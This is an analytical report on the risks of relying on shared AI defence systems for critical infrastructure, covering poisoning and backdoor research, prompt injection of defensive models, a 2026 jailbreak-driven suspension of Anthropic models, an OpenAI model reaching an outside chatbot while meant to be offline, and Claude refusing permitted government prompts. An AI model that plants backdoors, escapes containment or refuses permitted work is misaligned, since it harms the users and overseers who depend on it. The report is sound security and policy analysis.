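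*SoK*, a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes how this could happen. A grid operator uses an AI assistant from an outside supplier, which reads manuals, incident reports and notes about the network. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, so the assistant recommends a switching action that looks reasonable but is unsafe. An engineer who is short of time and tired of alerts accepts it. Neighbouring parts of the grid come under strain, while other automated tools reuse the same false information and delay the repair. If several grid operators use the same assistant and the same sources, tampering with one source could mislead all of them.

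The review also warns that protective AI can amplify a disturbance. For example, one system might detect a fault and disconnect a power line to protect it. The electricity then flows through other lines, where a second system detects an overload and disconnects those too. Together they black out the region, even though each was protecting its own equipment. Much simpler devices contributed to the North American blackout of August 2003 in this way. Protective relays sped up the failure by disconnecting lines that were overloaded but otherwise sound, and about 50 million people lost power.

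People are too slow to balance a power grid, so making them approve every action would not solve the problem. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation for actions that must happen within milliseconds, if designers build in safety limits and a fallback. They would require human approval for steps such as restoring service, where a mistake could do great harm and there is time to think.

There is little evidence about how often AI failures spread like this. Of the 226 sources in their review, Thapa and colleagues classed 157 as relevant to the new abilities AI gives attackers and defenders, and only 23 as relevant to failures that spread between systems. They attribute the shortage to the difficulty of observing such failures. Their power-grid case is a hypothetical scenario. The CrowdStrike outage shows that a fault in protective software can disrupt many industries at once, but it did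 not start with an AI system.

A widespread failure doesn't have to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) accepts that shared models could make failures happen together, but distinguishes severe disruption from a catastrophe that leaves no way to recover. The CrowdStrike outage was worldwide but almost over in ten days, because technicians could still reach the machines and knew what to do.

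### How attackers can use a shared model

The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, but attackers have also exploited widely shared software on purpose. *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), from GAO, the US government's audit office, compares the outage with the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders got into several federal agencies through a network-monitoring program that many agencies used. An AI defender that many organisations share would be a similarly attractive target, and it has some weaknesses that ordinary software does not.

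One weakness that defences can share is vulnerability to hostile input. A defensive model has to read emails, files and web pages written by attackers, who can try to word them so that the model mistakes them for something harmless or treats part of the text as an instruction. This is hard to prevent because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it has to examine as text. A message that fools the model in one company may well fool the same model in another, although different settings or additional filters could stop it.

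Attackers can also tamper with a model before anyone uses it by adding material to the data it learns from, which is called poisoning. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Thapa and colleagues note that a model with a backdoor can pass its tests if none of them includes the trigger. A backdoor in a defensive model might make it ignore one group of intruders while catching all the others, so its good record would give customers false confidence.

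*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The backdoor was harmless and made a model write gibberish when given a certain phrase. The largest models learned from over 20 times as much text as the smallest, and 250 documents were about 0.00016% of their training data. This contradicts the earlier view that an attacker would probably need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work reliably.

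An attacker trying to disable an AI defender would face a harder task. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and making a model overlook one kind of intrusion while it does everything else well may take far more poisoned data. Frontier models are also much larger than the ones in the experiment. The attacker would have to get the documents past the developer's filters, and later training might weaken the backdoor. The experiment shows that developers cannot rely on the quantity of their data to protect them, but it does not show that anyone could poison a commercial defensive model today.

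Backdoors can also be difficult to remove. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. A developer who discovered a backdoor in a widely used defensive model might have to withdraw it from every customer. A model that developed harmful aims could do equally widespread damage without an attacker.

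### One blind spot in several DNA-screening tools

Defences made by different companies can share a weakness. The research on DNA orders that led to the patches described earlier is an example. Wittmann and colleagues published the main results in *Science* in 2025, as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used open-source AI design software to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, and checked whether four screening tools would flag them. They made none of the proteins, so they had to predict which variants would still work.

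The screening tools relied heavily on resemblance to known dangerous sequences, which is sensible when the danger comes from nature or from people copying it, but not when AI has rewritten the sequence. A DNA maker that bought a second tool would have gained less protection than it expected, because both tools checked for the same kind of resemblance.

The researchers told the toolmakers and other specialists about the problem before publishing it and restricted access to the most sensitive data. DNA makers could benefit from the resulting patches without each hiring experts in protein design. But the patched tools still missed some variants, and they may share other weaknesses that nobody has looked for yet.

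### The case for a common platform

The DNA repair supports the best reply to worries about shared weaknesses, which is that when many organisations depend on a few suppliers, those suppliers can fix a problem for everyone. Repairs that depend on many separate groups can be as slow as those for the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported. A large platform can also afford full-time security staff, outside audits and thorough tests. A small water company that had to choose and run its own AI defender would probably end up with a worse one.

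The industry has also learned from the CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike now releases its fast updates in stages and lets customers decide when to install them. Microsoft announced that it and its partners would release all security product updates gradually and monitor their effects. It also began work on moving security products out of the kernel to run as ordinary apps do, so that a fault would do less damage (Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). The platform needed for this became generally available for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026). CrowdStrike, Bitdefender, ESET, SentinelOne and Sophos are among the companies that have worked on it (OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos*, 2026).

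These changes should make another outage like the one in July 2024 less likely, though they took more than two years and only reduce the use of the kernel. They also mean that competing security products share a new component. A defect in Microsoft's platform could affect several of these products at once, including ones a customer had bought from different companies for safety.

Central repair also has limits. CrowdStrike withdrew a bad file in 78 minutes, but its customers needed days to recover. If a shared AI defender missed an attack, its developer might correct the model within hours, but each customer would still have to find and remove any intruders who had already got in, perhaps while every security firm was busy with the same emergency.

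A common platform can therefore reduce the number of failures and still increase the harm. If 100 hospitals run separate defences, each with a 5% chance of a serious failure in a given year, an average of five fail each year, usually at different times. If all 100 move to one better-defended platform with a 2% annual chance of failure, the average falls to two a year, but all 100 fail together about once every 50 years.

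If every failure does the same harm, the common platform is clearly better. But a hospital that fails alone can send ambulances to its neighbours, which is impossible when they have failed too. In this example, the common platform is worse if a failure does more than 2.5 times as much harm per hospital when all of them fail together. Hospitals in the same region could easily exceed that threshold, while a school that loses a day of lessons probably suffers about as much harm whether it fails alone or with ninety-nine others.

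### What would decide between common and separate defences

The choice depends on several quantities that nobody has measured well. To estimate *β*, testers could run the leading AI defenders against the same set of realistic attacks and publish how often they all miss the same one. The set should include attacks developed against one defender and then tried on the others, since a real attacker would do the same. If few of these attacks worked on the other defenders, the case for buying from several suppliers would be strong. If most of them did, a second supplier would protect the customer against a bankruptcy or a billing dispute, but not much against an attacker. Better protection would then have to come from defences that work in a different way.

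Buyers would also need to know which of their products use the same model, but Thapa and colleagues point out that the inventories meant to list such components are still immature. Regulators could require suppliers to disclose which models they use. A public list would also help attackers choose a target, so a confidential register might be a reasonable compromise.

Central repair is fast enough if the last affected customer is restored before attackers can exploit the weakness. Companies usually announce when they released a fix, which is much earlier than when the last customer is restored. A supplier could rehearse a complete repair with some of its customers and publish how long it took. Large outages can also show how much worse it is when neighbouring services fail together, but only if somebody collects the evidence. Tully and colleagues know of no public or private body that can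 monitor US hospitals' systems in near real time, and they could study the outage only because they were already monitoring those systems for another purpose.

Current measurements are limited, but a small organisation with no security staff is probably safer on a common platform, as long as the supplier releases updates gradually. Services that have to stand in for one another, such as neighbouring hospitals or power companies, have much more to lose from sharing an AI defender. Anyone who proposes putting them all on the same one should bear the burden of proof.

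## Who can withdraw the protection

Customers can lose an AI defence system that works well if the supplier changes its terms or shuts down the model, or if a government orders the supplier to cut them off. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic disable two of its models, a few months after the Pentagon blacklisted the company for limiting how the armed forces could use its AI.

### The suspension of June 2026

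Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and was available to fewer customers. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*, Fable 5 has classifiers, which are programs that detect requests that look dangerous and pass them to a less capable model.

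On 12 June the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive, which normally stops sensitive technology from leaving the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. The company could not check the nationality of all its users, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

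The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that talks between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and US officials had prompted the order, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got a model of this class to describe restricted methods of attack, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, which cites Fortune. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, so its motives may have been mixed, but the warning could still have been sound.

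Officials may have had a more serious worry. The day before the order, Senator Mark Warner said General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency (NSA), had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours during an authorised test. No government agency has confirmed this, and Warner mentioned it to argue for faster testing of models before release. If it is even partly true, the government had good reason to care whether strangers could get past Fable 5's safeguards.

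Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In a demonstration, the jailbreak found a few minor vulnerabilities that experts already knew about and that other public models could find. Testers, including the US government and AISI, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every frontier developer would essentially stop them all from releasing new models.

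Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed the research and agreed with Anthropic. His support counts for more than Anthropic's own account because Anthropic wanted its product back on sale. But Anthropic also expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, and a government that believed Rudd's account might not have wanted to wait for that.

ENISA was among the defenders that lost access. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the preview version. Parts of the NSA also lost Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By 27 June, according to *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (Euronews,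 2026), the government had cleared Anthropic to restore the model to some American users, but even they had waited about two weeks.

Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos by 1 June, but the two sides were still negotiating the terms, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos*. ENISA therefore can't have had the model for as long as two weeks, which is hardly enough time to become dependent on it.

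Nobody appears to have publicly traced a successful attack to the suspension. This is only mildly reassuring, because the search for flaws can wait a fortnight or continue with another model, such as GPT-5.5, while an intruder has to be stopped immediately.

Some companies may have used Fable 5 without realising it. The National Law Review warns that internal tools and autonomous agents can send requests to a restricted model automatically, especially if they always switch to the latest model. It advises companies to check their model names, routing rules and fallback settings. A security team that had never made these checks would discover that it depended on a model only when alerts stopped arriving.

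### A supplier that sets limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over limits the company placed on the government's use of its AI model, Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic also held that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

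On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and indispensable.

Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. He made the formal designation on 3 March, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

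Some civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it within about a week. On 2 March the health department told its employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which is much easier to do before a withdrawal. By mid-April, according to news reports that the court cites, the NSA and NASA had begun using Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it.

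The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results conflict. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not qualify as a supply-chain risk under the law before her, which concerns the danger of an adversary sabotaging or subverting a system.

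On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that only its actions mattered. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not cover the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

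The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Lin found undisputed evidence that it could not. Anthropic supplies a model that does not change after delivery, and it can neither see the Pentagon's prompts nor shut the model down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before anyone uses it. The commercial service works very differently, and Anthropic disabled it within hours in June.

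The majority in Washington worried more about restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed. A milder case occurred in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix this, and nothing suggests malice. Testing would probably catch such refusals, though it could miss one that appears only in rare circumstances. A government that has its own copy of a model is fairly safe from a sudden shutdown, but it still depends on the supplier for the next version.

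### When the developer stops

Developers can also stop using a model because they are worried about the model itself. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and its own use of them with tools, after a model that should have been offline reached an outside chatbot. The pause lasted eleven days and ended on 1 October, according to cash.ch's *Nach Hacks*. OpenAI now trains its strongest models on stored copies of web content.

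Outside defenders probably didn't notice the pause. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI resumed training and internal use, which suggests that customers had kept their access throughout. An earlier pause, after the Hugging Face break-in in July, covered work in research clusters, according to an August post by OpenAI. A longer pause would affect defenders mainly by delaying the next model. But if OpenAI had seen the same behaviour in a model already guarding NATO's networks, it would have had to choose between leaving a suspect model in place and withdrawing the protection.

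### What slow switching costs

A customer who can change supplier in a day has little to fear from any of these decisions. If changing takes months, whoever can withdraw the protection has bargaining power over the customer, even if they never withdraw it.

Suppose a power company would lose $2 million a week on average without its AI defender, and would need ten weeks and $5 million to install and test a replacement. A withdrawal would cost it $25 million. If the supplier threatened to leave, the company should give in to any demand that would cost less than that, such as a higher price or access to the company's data. If it had already spent the $5 million on an alternative that could take over within a week, it would have no reason to concede more than $2 million. Preparing the alternative can therefore save the company more than it costs, even if the supplier never leaves.

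A supplier's power over its customer also depends on how much it needs that customer. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. Yet he and Trump allowed six months to replace Claude, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that time. The six months and the threat suggest that the Pentagon could not replace Claude quickly. But they might also have been ordinary caution, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a move to another supplier.

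A state can put much more pressure on a company in its territory than the company can put on the state. Hegseth's announcement threatened Anthropic's business with every firm that supplies the US military, which was far more than the Pentagon's own contract. The courts can limit such pressure, but slowly. Lin ruled six months after the first order, and in April the Washington court had refused to suspend the designation in the meantime. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's control over its supply of AI during a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

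Foreign customers are in the weakest position. ENISA had no part in the argument about the jailbreak and no say in how Washington settled it. It had also had to bargain for access, and Info.sk reports that the questions still open on 1 June included what access to the EU's own systems Anthropic would receive in return.

The June order also cut off American customers from both models, which gave the government a reason to end the suspension quickly. If suppliers learn to check nationality reliably, a future government could cut off its allies while its own banks and agencies kept access, and it would have less reason to hesitate.

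### What a defender could switch to

The cheapest precaution is a second supplier. This would have worked well in June, because the directive covered only two models from one company. A second American supplier would not help European defenders if the US government restricted every American developer. The second contract also has to cover the right model. OpenAI's standard model is a poor substitute for the version it gives to vetted defenders, so a customer needs to pass the vetting before an emergency.

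A national model would protect a country against foreign governments cutting off its access. Calls for an independent European model began when Anthropic left EU bodies out of the first group of Mythos users, and Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) described the suspension as a "wake-up call". But the models that lead AISI's tests come from American and Chinese companies, so most countries would start well behind. A national supplier can also quarrel with its own government, as Anthropic did, or go bankrupt.

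Open-weight models offer a quicker way to become independent, because nobody can take a downloaded copy away. AISI lists this among their benefits. In July 2026 it estimated, by combining different tests, that they trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The table gives its results for short tasks that each need one skill. The costs are based on the developers' advertised prices and cover only tasks that both models in the same row of the table solved every time.

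| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Months behind | Cost per task, open and closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | $6.12 and $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | $0.28 and $12.50 |

The seven-month figure comes from AISI's ranges, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* cites a separate study that puts GLM-5, a related model, 5.7 months behind the frontier.

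AISI also estimates that the length of cyber task a model can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the frontier could manage tasks about 55% as long as the frontier model could, and one seven months behind about 36% as long. These figures are rough, and the real loss may be larger, because the estimated lag leaves out the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. All these tests measure attack, so they are a fair guide to how well a model finds flaws but a poor guide to how well it notices an intruder.

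Whether the lag matters depends on the attacker. Criminals who cannot get the best closed models will use the same open ones, so a defender with a local copy at least has similar tools. Against a state with frontier models, that defender would be months behind. The developer may also stop publishing new versions. If AISI's trend continued, frontier models would handle tasks almost six times as long after another year, while the defender's copy would not have improved.

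A small water company is unlikely to have the hardware and skilled staff needed to run an open-weight model well. The strongest open-weight models AISI tested are also Chinese, and a European ministry may worry about backdoors in them. For many organisations, it makes sense to use a closed model every day and keep an open one installed and tested as a backup. The open model would do the job less well, but it would be available the same day if access to the closed model were withdrawn.

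### Why someone should be able to switch it off

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, which makes it both dependable and dangerous. If a widely used defensive model turned out to have a backdoor or harmful aims, its users would want somebody to be able to withdraw it everywhere at once. From this point of view, the power used to cut off ENISA is a safety measure, and the world would be worse if nobody had it.

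Anthropic accepts much of this. In its statement on the June directive, it supports giving governments the power to block unsafe models through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A letter that arrived without details at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon falls well short of that. Nationality was also a poor measure of risk, since the order would have let an American criminal keep Fable 5 while cutting off a European security agency. The government could answer that export controls were the law it had available, and that a dangerous jailbreak can spread around the world before a careful process finishes.

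An emergency power with a quick review would meet part of both concerns. IBTimes UK, citing Politico, reports that by 18 June Anthropic and the White House were drafting a shared way to score jailbreaks. The score would depend on how far a bypass went, what abilities it opened up and whether it had any real effect. With such a scale, officials could ask for a repair after a minor bypass and reserve full withdrawal for a serious one.

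Dependence makes the power to withdraw a model harder to use. Suppose that leaving a suspect model running would do 1,000 units of harm if it is dangerous, and that withdrawing it would do its users 10 units of harm. Withdrawal is then the better choice once the chance of danger exceeds 1%. If those users have let their other defences decay, so that withdrawal would do them 200 units of harm, the threshold rises to 20%. A responsible official would then have to leave in place a model with a 15% chance of being dangerous, because so many hospitals and power companies could not manage without it.

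A fallback therefore helps even people who are never cut off, because it lets the authorities act on weaker suspicions. Developers could keep an older version running for vetted defenders, much as happened in June, when Cisco and Dragos kept the preview. That works unless the older version has the same fault, in which case the defenders will need a model from somewhere else or people who can do the work without one.

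## How reliance weakens human skill and judgement

People can take over from an AI defence system only if they notice that it has gone wrong and still know how to do its work. Reliance on AI can weaken both abilities. People tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right, which is a form of automation bias, and they gradually lose skills they no longer use.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation weakens human skill and judgement in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the tasks they do not know how to automate. These tend to be the rare, hard cases, and automation has removed the routine work that taught people how to handle them.

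A skilled plant operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and overcorrects. An expert who has spent years watching the automation may perform like a novice when they have to take over, at a time when something is wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack that experience.

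The same could happen in a security team whose AI handles routine alerts. Its senior analysts learned what normal traffic looks like by reading thousands of harmless alerts. A recruit who sees only the alerts the AI cannot classify gets the hardest cases without that preparation.

### When people stop checking

Even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, according to Bainbridge. An automatic alarm can watch instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Companies also install a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, then ask a person to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since the person can only judge whether the results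 look acceptable.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friend from foe contributed to both accidents. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Established practice also favoured the automated settings, so crew inattention alone does not explain the accidents. An operator who follows a procedure that favours the machine may not be biased, and better individual judgement would not correct the procedure.

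People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

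Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people follow advice on a similar task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, whether they called it extensively tested or still in training, and whether its advice was right.

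Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people changed their answers after AI advice. People with the least background in AI had about a 20% chance of doing so. The chance peaked at 25% among people who knew a little more and fell to 16% among those with the most background. A little knowledge may make people too trusting, but the figures include changes from wrong to right, so they measure the AI's influence rather than bias.

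Kahn and her co-authors then gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the picture against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task.

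Military education may explain the gap, but the experiment did not isolate its effect, and the cadets took part three years after the civilians. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training (8.5% against 4.6%), while the civilians barely distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure may be misleading. Each of the 702 civilians had five easier rounds and a four-in-nine chance of getting an AI adviser in each, which gives an expected total of about 1,560 trials with AI advice. The analysis has 1,592, close to that total, which suggests that it includes trials where the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a participant who was right from the start and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and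 colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

Neither experiment measured errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. These may matter most to a defender who relies on AI to detect intruders. The AI was also wrong about half the time, and the survey took the cadets only about 12 minutes, so it did not test how people behave after months of using a machine that is nearly always right.

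An AI system that is almost always right may be the hardest to supervise. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an AI defender gets 1% of alerts wrong and an analyst catches 80% of its mistakes, so 0.2% of alerts end in an error. An upgrade cuts the AI's mistakes to 0.2% of alerts, but the analyst now sees them so rarely that she catches only 5%. The final error rate is 0.19%, almost the same as before, although the AI makes a fifth as many mistakes.

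### When people stop practising

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken a skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations, then used it on some days and not others. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

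The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to them, so something else may have changed between the periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution for a similar reason in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often male, though the fall in detection remained after adjustment for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, so the growths that doctors missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones.

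Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of almost 28 years. The doctors may have become less attentive rather than less able, perhaps because they had got used to waiting for the marker on the screen. Fortune (2025) reported that Romańczyk suspected overreliance on AI was part of the cause. The difference matters when people are the fallback for an AI system, because a warning might restore their attention within a day, while a lost skill needs retraining.

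A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The inexperienced doctors improved while using AI, but after they stopped they were not clearly better or worse than at the start.

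Both studies could be right. Pedersen and colleagues counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, while Budzyń and colleagues counted adenomas of any size, so doctors who became careless about small growths would look worse only in the Polish figures. The Polish doctors could also expect to have the AI back on another day, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Norwegian trial also cannot rule out a modest loss. It estimates that experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp fell by 7%, with a range from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. This overlaps with the Polish estimate of a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, which has a range from an 11% fall to a 47% fall. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians only in the Polish study.

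In security work, as in these examinations, a person looks for something that software may also flag. But the Polish doctors found adenomas in about a quarter of examinations and kept practising on days without AI, whereas a network analyst may wait months for a serious intrusion and never work without the AI. The loss of skill could therefore be worse in security, although security teams can replay old attacks for practice. The medical evidence is a good reason to look for the same effect in security, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be.

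No comparable study of cyber analysts appears to exist. In Khaleej Times' *AI in cybersecurity* (2026), executives of two security companies warn that a team may see fewer alerts and cleaner dashboards while knowing less about what its AI filtered out or missed. This is plausible, but it is the opinion of people with products to sell. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, which is hard to arrange for a detector because it raises no alert when it misses an attack, just as when there is no attack.

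A lost backup skill can sometimes be restored. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary. The academy brought it back in 2015 out of concern that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite system. This was fairly easy because the old method still worked. A security team that went as long without investigating intrusions by hand would find that many of its old methods no longer did.

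Lessons alone would not restore the skill either. Bainbridge warned that people who learn a process in a classroom, without practical exercises, will probably not understand or remember much of it. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, if that is not possible, practise on a simulator. Exercises with the AI switched off would give a security team the same kind of practice.

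### Formal authority and real control

A person may have the right to overrule an AI defender but be unable to use it well. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and enough power and time to deal with obstacles. Armed forces often describe a similar loop, which the US Air Force officer John Boyd divided into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act.

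A duty officer at a power company might be allowed to overrule the company's AI defender at any time, but she sees only what the AI shows her. If it reduces 10,000 events to 20 alerts, she can reject any of those alerts, but she won't know if it left out an important event.

When the AI flags an attack coming through a supplier's connection, the officer needs to know what the supplier normally does to judge the alert. She may have one minute to orient herself, whereas Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process.

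The screen then recommends cutting off the supplier and starts a countdown. She can approve with one click, but to refuse she must write an explanation, and if the attack is real, she will be blamed for refusing. Although she formally makes the decision, the design of the screen largely determines it.

Even if she refuses and presses the stop button, the AI may already have disconnected hundreds of machines that nobody on duty knows how to reconnect by hand. Or the button may switch off all protection at once during an attack, so that using her authority to stop the AI would be more dangerous than not using it.

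Requiring her to approve more actions would leave her even less time for each. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. The company could let the AI block suspicious connections by itself, as long as people set its limits in advance, can check independently what it did and can change its instructions. Bainbridge thought that nobody should build a plant that could fail within seconds if a reliable automatic response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. A company under attack, or armed forces that fear an enemy's automated weapons, may not have that choice.

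### Comparing whole systems

The overall performance of an AI-assisted team is better compared with what people would achieve alone than with a perfect expert, because unaided people also make mistakes, get tired and miss alerts.

Doctors find more adenomas in bowel examinations when they use AI. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial with 795 patients, reports that doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients when they used AI and 46.6% when they did not. The gain is smaller in routine practice. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, which covers about 17,600 procedures, reports detection rates of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without it. Most of the additional growths were very small, and AI did not significantly change the detection of advanced adenomas.

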